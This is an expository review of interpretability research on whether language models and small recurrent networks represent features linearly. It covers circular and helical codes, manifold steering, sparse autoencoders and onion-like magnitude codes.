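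They then intervened on the activation vector at the word for the day. They trained a linear probe to map the vector's top five principal components to the ideal circle, moved the point to another day's position, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the models' preferred answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector. It usually worked better than replacing the five principal components with those from a prompt about the other day. Since the intervention also erased prompt-specific information in the rest of the vector, the circle's plane must contain nearly everything about the day that the models use for this task.

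Intervening on the plane that the SAE found also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 in the model's scores, compared with 2.58 for a plane found by a probe trained on the task. But the SAE's plane, found without supervision, was more robust. When reused at layer 6, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's layer-8 plane had almost no effect there.

They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, where no real input would put it. The results suggested that Mistral reads the day from the angle, but didn't establish that it then rotates the vector to get the answer, because the interventions changed only the starting day, not the later steps.

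### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, followed a similar computation further. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. In GPT-J, the activation vectors for numbers varied in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, and their first principal component rose roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a linear function of

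a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one value of T, this is an ordinary helix, which circles as it moves forward. With four values, it is a line combined with four circles.

On these circles, adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 37 lies at 252° and 45 at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 162°, which add up to 295.2°, the position of 82. The period-100 circle alone would be easy to misread because 82 and 83 are only 3.6° apart on it, but they are 36° apart on the period-10 circle.

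To test the fitted model, they ran GPT-J on one problem and replaced the vector for a with the fitted vector for a different number. The table gives the largest increase at any layer in the score of the answer that is correct for the new number. They compared this with the results of using the real vector for the new number, an equal count of principal components, and a polynomial in a.

| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
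|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix accounts for most of the effect in addition and subtraction. It did worse than principal components on the other three tasks, so the vectors probably contain further structure that the model uses for those tasks. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the fit's success isn't due merely to its flexibility.

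In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The other two models also have a helix for the sum, though Llama seems to depend on it less.

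The helix contains a straight line along which addition would be simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark found preliminary evidence that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it relied on this line, because the positions of numbers along it are noisy. They compare the helix to decimal digits, which make addition more reliable than reading a single length off a slide rule.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why a model would need a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

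After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, explaining 98.5% of the variance, but this does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the vector's position in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed where the model inserted a line break.

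The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying each by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. If both quantities lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to the count times the width. With 45 characters on the current line, the count times the width is 2,250 for a width of 50 and 3,600 for a width of 80, so the head would respond more strongly when the end of the line was further away. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between two angles and is largest when they match. The head can rotate one curve slightly so that the angles match just before the line is full.

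Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the vectors for the character count with those for the line width. In the residual stream, the two sets of vectors had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After one head's matrices had transformed them, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A single head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

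The model represents quantities on curves when it has to match them, but the final step only requires subtraction and uses a nearly linear layout. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. One such boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

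### Why these shapes appear

Models may not need to develop these shapes for a particular computation, because the statistics of text already favour them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table with a row and a column for each month can show how often each pair occurs together compared with what chance would predict. If the entries depend only on the distance between months, each row is the previous one shifted by one place.

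The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves around the year. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of a table like this for the entire vocabulary. The slowest wave gives each month the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which form a circle. Faster waves add cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, which bend the circle out of its plane. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the amplitude of the nth wave is proportional to

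1/√(1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ measures how slowly it falls off. Sequences with two ends, such as the years of a century, give open curves with similar ripples.

The predicted shapes closely matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of language models. The circle of months still appeared when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months from the table and used embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The many other words that carry seasonal information, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to recover the order of the months.

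The theory also explains why a linear probe can succeed when a feature is arranged on a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. In the simplest case, one sine wave accounts for 61% of the line's variance, three for 83% and ten for 94%. A high R² from a linear probe, like the 0.985 for character counts, therefore doesn't distinguish a line from a rippled curve.

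Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, but their only evidence for language models is that the predictions match the measurements. Their theory also does not explain how a model computes with the shapes. They cite a paper by Feucht and colleagues, subtitled "Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts", which suggests that Llama may not answer calendar questions by rotating a seven-day circle.

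Distances along the curves also seem to reflect how far apart the represented values are. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) proved that if the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on how far apart they are, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. On dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, they found a correlation of 0.97. For years in GPT-2 Small, ordinary distances fitted badly because the model spreads recent years further apart. When they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year OpenAI released the model, the correlation was 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one fitted badly, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

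Modell and colleagues also suggest why extra dimensions are useful. If a vector contains only a value z, a weighted sum of its coordinates can only rise or fall with z. If it also contains z², a weighted sum can peak in the middle, so a later neuron could respond to the 1950s but not to the 1910s or the 1990s. They add that the circles of days and months in Mistral, which look flat from above, weave up and down through a third dimension.

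### Linear but multi-dimensional

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of this. Modell and colleagues state a multi-dimensional version in which the activation vector is a sum

ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …,

where ρ₁ is the strength of the first feature and v₁ is a vector of length 1 that can move around within the feature's own subspace. If v₁ never moves, this is the ordinary hypothesis. If it moves round a circle, the feature has a value as well as a strength. Features still add and scale, which are the properties Olah thought mattered most. Linear methods also still work to a large extent. A linear probe found the plane of the days and read both coordinates, and SAE directions led Engels and colleagues to the circle in the first place.

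Lee and colleagues nevertheless list circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) objects that distances between points carry meaning in these representations, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about directions. In the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that one could rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature", and called this "a common move".

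The multi-dimensional version is precise, but it predicts less. It implies that the days of the week occupy a subspace, but not how they are arranged there. A researcher therefore can't use it to work out what lies between Monday and Thursday, or how to move any day forward by one.

The second problem appears on the circle when we add the step from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43). The result should be Friday, but it is (−1.28, 1.22), which is too far from the centre and, at an angle of 136°, lies between Wednesday and Thursday. The seven steps from one day to the next all point in different directions and add up to zero, so no single vector moves every day to the next in the way that one vector can turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman".

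A researcher needs only the plane to find where a network represents the day, but also needs the curve to explain or control how the network gets from one day to another.

### What lies between the days

One practical test is to move an activation vector in a straight line from one stored value to another and watch the output. If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, the midpoint between two days three steps apart is cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.22 of the radius from the center, where no day is stored.

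Suppose later layers score each day by taking the dot product with its stored vector. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday score 0.05. This lead is so small that the model's output would probably be uncertain. Ripples shrink the lead, and if the second wave has more than about a third of the first wave's amplitude, Monday and Thursday score higher at the midpoint than the days between them. In the formula of Karkada and colleagues, the second wave always has at least half the amplitude of the first. If days follow this formula, a straight path should skip from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday and Wednesday.

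In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) observed such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B and called them teleportation. They gave the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they moved the activation vector from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve, which they call manifold steering, or in a straight line.

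For each way of measuring distance between activation vectors, the table shows how well those distances correlate with distances along the output curve. It also shows how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering (lower is better).

| Answers | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
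| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. Steering in a straight line strayed about 2.8 times as far on average, and near the middle of the line it sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any of the days.

However, the comparison favours the curve by design. The fitted curve passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday, and we would expect those vectors to produce Tuesday and Wednesday. A chain of short straight lines from day to day would pass through the same points, so the curve's advantage over one long straight line doesn't show that its smooth path between neighbouring days is right. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where we would expect activations to resemble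 the outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran another test that avoids the first problem. They started with a path along the output curve and searched for activation vectors that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines, and for ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24. This is better evidence that the model's outputs depend on the curve's shape, though the match for ages is loose.

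Similar results appear outside calendars and counting. When a language model learned from its prompt that words were arranged on a five-by-five grid, Wurgaft and colleagues could steer it along one axis of the grid with little change along the other. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering in a straight line between two positions produced a blurred car, while following the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering also pushed a model's predictions well away from a target distribution of numbers, while following the curve kept them closer.

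### Unreliable steering vectors

Steering usually adds a difference-in-means vector, averaged over pairs of texts that differ in a behaviour, rather than following a known curve. On the circle of days, the average step to the next day would be zero. For behaviours such as agreeing with the user, nobody knows the shape in advance, but a shape unsuited to this method might still be detectable in the data.

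Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such traces in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the steering direction separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Different types of prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

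Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, and a researcher can check how well the differences between pairs agree before relying on a steering vector. But agreement can also be low without a curve, because the pairs are noisy or the dataset mixes several behaviours that each have their own direction. The correlations support the claim that one direction is not enough, but they don't show that the underlying representation is non-linear.

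### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

SAEs learn directions, so they have to represent a curve with a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways they can do this. In compact capture, a few latents act as coordinates for the whole curve and are all active at every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere. In dilution, which falls between the two, many latents overlap and partly duplicate each other. Bhalla and colleagues were mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, as were many of those who worked on manifold steering.

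They trained SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The result depended on how many latents could be active at once. Very few led to shattering, around four gave the best compact capture, and larger numbers led to dilution. They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies.

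On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. On the curve for temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Each label makes sense by itself, but neither suggests that the two latents belong to the same feature. A dictionary of clearly labelled latents is therefore weak evidence that the underlying features are one-dimensional.

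Dividing a curve among several features can still preserve its shape. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary similar to an SAE's and found ten features for the character count, two or three of which are active at a time. Together, the ten features closely reconstructed the curve through all 150 counts, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction. The features also led the researchers to the curve. They had little success with probing and interventions at first, because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

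To recover curves automatically, one has to work out which latents belong together. The cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues used can miss members of a group, because latents at opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted the Ising model from physics, in which the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

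exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active overall. After allowing for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong value of either sign suggests that the two latents describe the same curve, because latents that share coordinates are active together and latents that cover different stretches of the curve exclude each other.

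In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this measure and a simpler one based on how often latents are active together separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity did not separate them. The test was small, but when applied to a whole SAE, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given these categories in advance, as well as a new group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one feature, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

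## Representations that no linear subspace separates, and how common they are

Circular and helical representations are curved, but each lies in its own linear subspace, so a linear method can at least locate them. An onion representation stores several items along the same directions and distinguishes them only by order of magnitude, so no linear subspace contains one item without the others.

For example, the single number 0.372 can store the digits 3, 7 and 2. Each digit can be changed by adding a multiple of its place value. Adding −2 × 0.01 changes the 7 to a 5, whatever the other digits are, and gives 0.352 here. But no weighted sum can recover the middle digit, because that digit returns to 0 each time the first digit goes up.

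If the digits are random, the best linear probe explains 99% of the variance in the first digit, 1% in the middle one and 0.01% in the last. To read the middle digit, one has to subtract the first. For example, subtracting 0.3 from 0.372 leaves 0.072, in which 7 is the leading nonzero digit.

### A network that has to remember a sequence

Csordás and colleagues found this kind of code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. In their repeat task, the network receives up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and has to output the same tokens in order. It receives each output as its next input. Everything it remembers about the sequence has to fit into the hidden state at the marker.

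The networks' hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions. The network with 48 dimensions repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, the one with 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated almost all of them.

A GRU updates its hidden state h by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t u_t.

Here u_t is new content computed from the current token and the previous state, and z_t is a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. A value near 1 overwrites the entry, and a value near 0 preserves it.

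In a network of size 64, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. If they are at 0.5 for the first token, 0.2 for the second and 0.08 for the third, the first token's content enters with a weight of 0.5, and the next two updates multiply it by 0.8 and 0.92, which leaves 0.37. The second token has a final weight of 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.18, and the third 0.08, so each token has about half the weight of the one before. In a network of size 1,024, the gates for different entries closed sharply at different positions, so each token was stored in its own group of entries.

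Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model to show that a memory based on decaying scales can work. It multiplies the vector for the first token by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on, and adds the results. The sequence C, A, C becomes C + 0.4A + 0.16C. The output layer picks the strongest token, which is C. The model receives C as its next input and subtracts it at full strength, leaving 0.4A + 0.16C, so the next output is A. Subtracting 0.4A leaves only the last C. They trained five copies of this model, and all five repeated every test sequence correctly.

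### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

They didn't set out to find an onion representation. They tested three hypotheses in turn, each with its own intervention on the hidden state:

1. **Each position has its own subspace.** They used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each position occupies.
2. **Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace.** A network that has just output A could then look for a stored pair that starts with A and output the other token. Sequences with repeated tokens would need some further mechanism.
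3. **Each position has its own scale.** To replace the token at position j, they added sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old) to the hidden state. The vectors e_new and e_old stand for the two tokens, sⱼ holds a scale for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They learned the token vectors from data, along with a formula by which the scales change smoothly from one position to the next.

An intervention should make the network output exactly the altered sequence. The table shows the share of interventions that did, averaged over five networks of each size.

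| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, swapping subspaces almost never worked, while the onion intervention usually did. Its success depended on the decaying scales. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control the decay and learned only the rest, accuracy fell from 87% to 21%.

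The tests in the three rows aren't equally hard, because the one for single positions swaps about half the tokens at once, while the other two change one token at a time. But this difference doesn't explain the failures in small networks, because a network with a subspace for each position would also pass the test for pairs.

The last column shows that the onion intervention also works 94% of the time in networks that keep each position in a separate subspace, so its success alone is not enough to show that a network uses an onion representation. Its scales can differ from entry to entry, so it can also fit a code in which different entries hold different tokens. The evidence for an onion representation in the small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear interventions and on the pattern of the gates.

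### Could DAS have missed the subspaces?

Csordás and colleagues checked whether DAS can work in networks this small. They trained more GRUs on the same task but replaced the fed-back outputs with a blank token, so the networks couldn't remove one token at a time. At size 64, these GRUs solved the task, and DAS found subspaces for pairs of tokens with an accuracy of 0.95, so small size alone doesn't explain why DAS failed in the original networks of that size. The control can't rule out that explanation at size 48, where DAS scored only 0.18 and the control network itself did poorly.

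Probes gave the same picture. This is how often different probes recovered the whole sequence from the hidden state at size 64:

| Probe | With fed-back outputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion (peels off one token at a time) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The MLP probe barely outperformed the linear one on the onion representation, though a large enough MLP could in principle learn to peel it. The comparisons in which MLP probes rarely beat linear ones on language models might therefore miss an onion representation. Both probes would fail, and a researcher would probably conclude that the information was absent.

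Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion representation develops because it saves space. A linear code would need a distinguishable direction for each of the 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions, while an onion representation needs only 30 directions at different scales. But the control networks stored the same sequences in 64 dimensions in a form that a linear probe could mostly decode. So a linear code fits, yet training still led to an onion representation when the network could peel. The shortage of space probably matters, but so does what the later computation can decode.

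### Linear in some senses

An onion representation is still linear in some senses. The onion intervention treats the hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each token in its position, which is all that linear storage in the sense of Garg and colleagues requires. Adding the same vector also replaces A with B in second place in every sequence, so steering vectors work, at least 83% of the time.

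Yao and colleagues distinguish several linear representation hypotheses. The small GRUs fit the one about displacements, such as the step from king to queen, but not those about decoding and subspaces. A researcher who only tried steering would therefore conclude that the representation is linear, even though linear probes could decode almost nothing from it.

The number 0.372 is also a simplification of the real networks. In the fitted intervention, each entry of the hidden state can have its own scale, so a token's vectors in first and second place needn't be exactly parallel. Some information about position may lie in these small differences of direction, but if so, neither DAS nor an MLP probe could use them.

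### The case that such codes are rare

The networks that learned onion representations were tiny, and larger ones trained on the same task used linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues also acknowledge that onion representations work for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not for looking up an arbitrary item. These representations are less useful in a transformer, because attention can access each earlier token separately instead of relying on one vector for the whole sequence.

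The result for larger networks may not carry over to language models, because a network's size probably matters only relative to what it has to store. A GRU of size 1,024 has more than a hundred dimensions for each of its nine tokens. A language model may have a few thousand dimensions for far more features, and Csordás and colleagues argue that this could create the same pressure to compress. They also found that the code works with 16-bit numbers, so low numerical precision wouldn't prevent a language model from using it.

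The other main argument is that, as of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no exception in a pretrained large language model. They counted the circular representations of days and months as multi-dimensional linear features, so an exception would have to be an encoding that no linear subspace captures.

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reports at least one candidate: a behavioural feature in two pretrained models that a non-linear map could control and a linear map trained in the same way could not. This is not yet a clear exception, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible map can itself compute what it seems to find. Earlier evidence for non-linear storage came from probes, such as a 2021 experiment, cited by Sutter and colleagues, in which a non-linear probe for the grammatical structure of sentences did better than a linear one with the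 same number of parameters. Matching the parameter counts makes it less likely that the non-linear probe simply had more capacity to learn the task, but the result doesn't show that the model uses the structure.

### Magnitude in transformers

*Order by Scale* demonstrated a related code in a small transformer without MLPs. The model had to copy two tokens in order, and it stored their order in the relative strength of their vectors. In a simplified version of this code, A followed by B becomes 0.7A + 0.3B, and B followed by A becomes 0.3A + 0.7B.

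If each token has its own axis, the first token has the largest coordinate, so a linear classifier can identify it. But with three or more tokens, the classifier can't reliably identify the second, because that token's coordinate falls between the others. Scoring tokens higher for larger coordinates selects the first token, while scoring them higher for smaller coordinates selects a token that isn't there.

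Sparse autoencoders can partly capture this code. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained them on the same toy model and found a latent whose strength correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Rescaling this latent swapped the two outputs in 78% of the cases where it was active. A researcher who recorded only whether the latent was active would have missed what it encodes. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such codes in large language models to future work.

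Studies of magnitude in pretrained transformers don't fill this gap. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the length of activation vectors in Pythia models, using disturbances of equal size. Changing the direction damaged the models' text predictions up to 43 times as much as changing the length, although changing the length did more damage to subject-verb agreement. Length evidently matters, but an onion representation depends on the relative strengths of the items inside a vector, which stay the same when the whole vector is scaled.

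*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined how language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent numbers, times and places. In all the layers analysed, the distances between activation vectors fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. If the points lie along a straight line, the encoding is linear in the number's logarithm but not in the number itself, so whether it counts as an exception to linearity depends on which of the two is taken as the feature.

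The same paper found that a linear intervention had a specific effect in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, and almost none in later layers, where it was strongest. Either the models don't use the pattern in the later layers, or a linear intervention is the wrong way to change it.

### Recurrent models in current use

Recurrent designs such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are a current alternative to the attention used in transformers. *M²RNN* (2026) classes both as linear recurrent networks, where "linear" describes how the state changes over time. The network multiplies its old state by factors that depend on the current input and adds new content, without applying an activation function to the old state. This lets it process many tokens in parallel during training, which a GRU can't do.

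A linear update doesn't rule out an onion representation. If the state is multiplied by 0.4 at every step, the latest token has a scale of 1, the one before it 0.4 and the one before that 0.16. These are the toy model's scales in reverse order, and the toy model's memory also changes only by addition. The size of the state is a better reason to doubt that recurrent models with linear updates use such a code. According to *M²RNN*, a large state is critical for modelling language well, and non-linear recurrent networks have lagged mainly because their states were smaller. So the recurrent models in use have more room in their states than the small GRUs had.

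The most direct comparison with transformers used sparse autoencoders. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, trained them on Mamba-130M and on the transformer Pythia-160M. For each latent in Pythia, they found the latent in Mamba whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it most closely. They then repeated the comparison within Pythia to see how much of the difference was due to the architecture:

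| Comparison with Pythia's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| Another SAE trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

A random baseline stayed below 0.2. Changing the architecture therefore made only slightly more difference than retraining the same one. Individual neurons in the two models matched much less well, averaging 0.291.

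This is good evidence that Mamba and transformers share many directions, but we can learn little from it about onion representations. The SAEs read the residual stream, which both architectures have, and not the fixed-size recurrent state in which Mamba carries information from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues did find that Mamba often writes information about a token into this state only when it reaches the next token, but this concerns when the information is written, not how it is represented. Comparing SAEs can also show only that two models share directions, not that they lack other kinds of representation.

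*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) emphasizes the differences more, reporting that Mamba groups features in an architecture-specific way. However, its SAEs for the two models had dictionaries of different relative sizes. It also treated every latent as simply active or inactive before comparing them, which discards the differences in activation strength that a magnitude-based code would use.

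*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering a subspace of Mamba's activations improved its benchmark results. But a signal that a probe reads in a recurrent model can be a poor guide to how the model works, as Jiang (2026) found for Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Some of Mamba-2's heads (parallel units within a layer) react strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. Suppressing the output of the heads a probe had identified raised the model's loss by 1.5 to 7.3, while disturbing the quantity the probe reads changed the loss by at most 0.16. Suppressing a second, almost entirely different set of heads had at least as large an effect as suppressing the first.

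### Why published examples can't show how common exceptions are

It is hard to estimate from published cases how common exceptions are, because many papers use linear methods, which are unlikely to find any. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 11 papers give examples that support the linear representation hypothesis and six give counterexamples. Four of the six concern circles or spirals, which may be linear on a broader definition. Nearly 40 other papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cites the success of linear probes, of steering along single directions and of sparse autoencoders as support for the weak hypothesis. All of these methods look for directions, so their success doesn't show how much they miss.

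The features may also differ in how much of the variance in the activations they explain. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a small network learned to compute two independent properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly non-linear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

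Part of the reason is that the network learns easy properties first, and whatever it learns first accounts for more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a non-linear property in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of p and q is true, it can compute "p or q" and "p and q" and subtract the second from the first, or it can compute "p but not q" and "q but not p" and add them. The two pairs discard different information, so no function can convert one pair into the other. A network that mixes several such methods spreads the property thinly over many dimensions.

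These experiments are not direct evidence of non-linear storage, because their output layer is linear and the hard property must therefore be linearly accessible just before it, however little variance it explains. "Non-linear" refers here to how the property depends on the input. A linear probe trained on the hard property could therefore find it. Methods that start from variance are more likely to miss it. These include principal component analysis and, to some extent, sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct as much of the activation vector as possible. Such methods are even less likely to reveal a property that a linear probe can't read.

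The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about the similarity between Mamba and Pythia, since the features that match best may be the simple ones that any language model would learn.

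Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect. They found similar biases in transformers, as well as a bias towards features that are common in the training data. Causal experiments don't remove the problem, because researchers usually use the same tools to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contributions of others, making that feature appear to be the only cause.

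Homomorphic encryption, their extreme example of what a search could miss, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can therefore use information systematically even though no simple method can read it at any step. They note that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why trained networks tend towards simpler formats. This favours linearity, but it doesn't rule out the many formats that are more complex than a linear direction and simpler than encryption.

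They mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that anything the known features can't explain stands out. Csordás and colleagues found the onion representations this way. The repeat task has one correct output for each sequence, and the small GRUs nearly always produced it, so the researchers could tell that their linear hypotheses had failed to explain the behaviour and went on to inspect the gates. No one has a comparably complete account of what a large language model does, so the lack of confirmed onion representations in these models is only weak evidence that such representations are rare there, particularly as the usual linear and MLP probes might not detect them.
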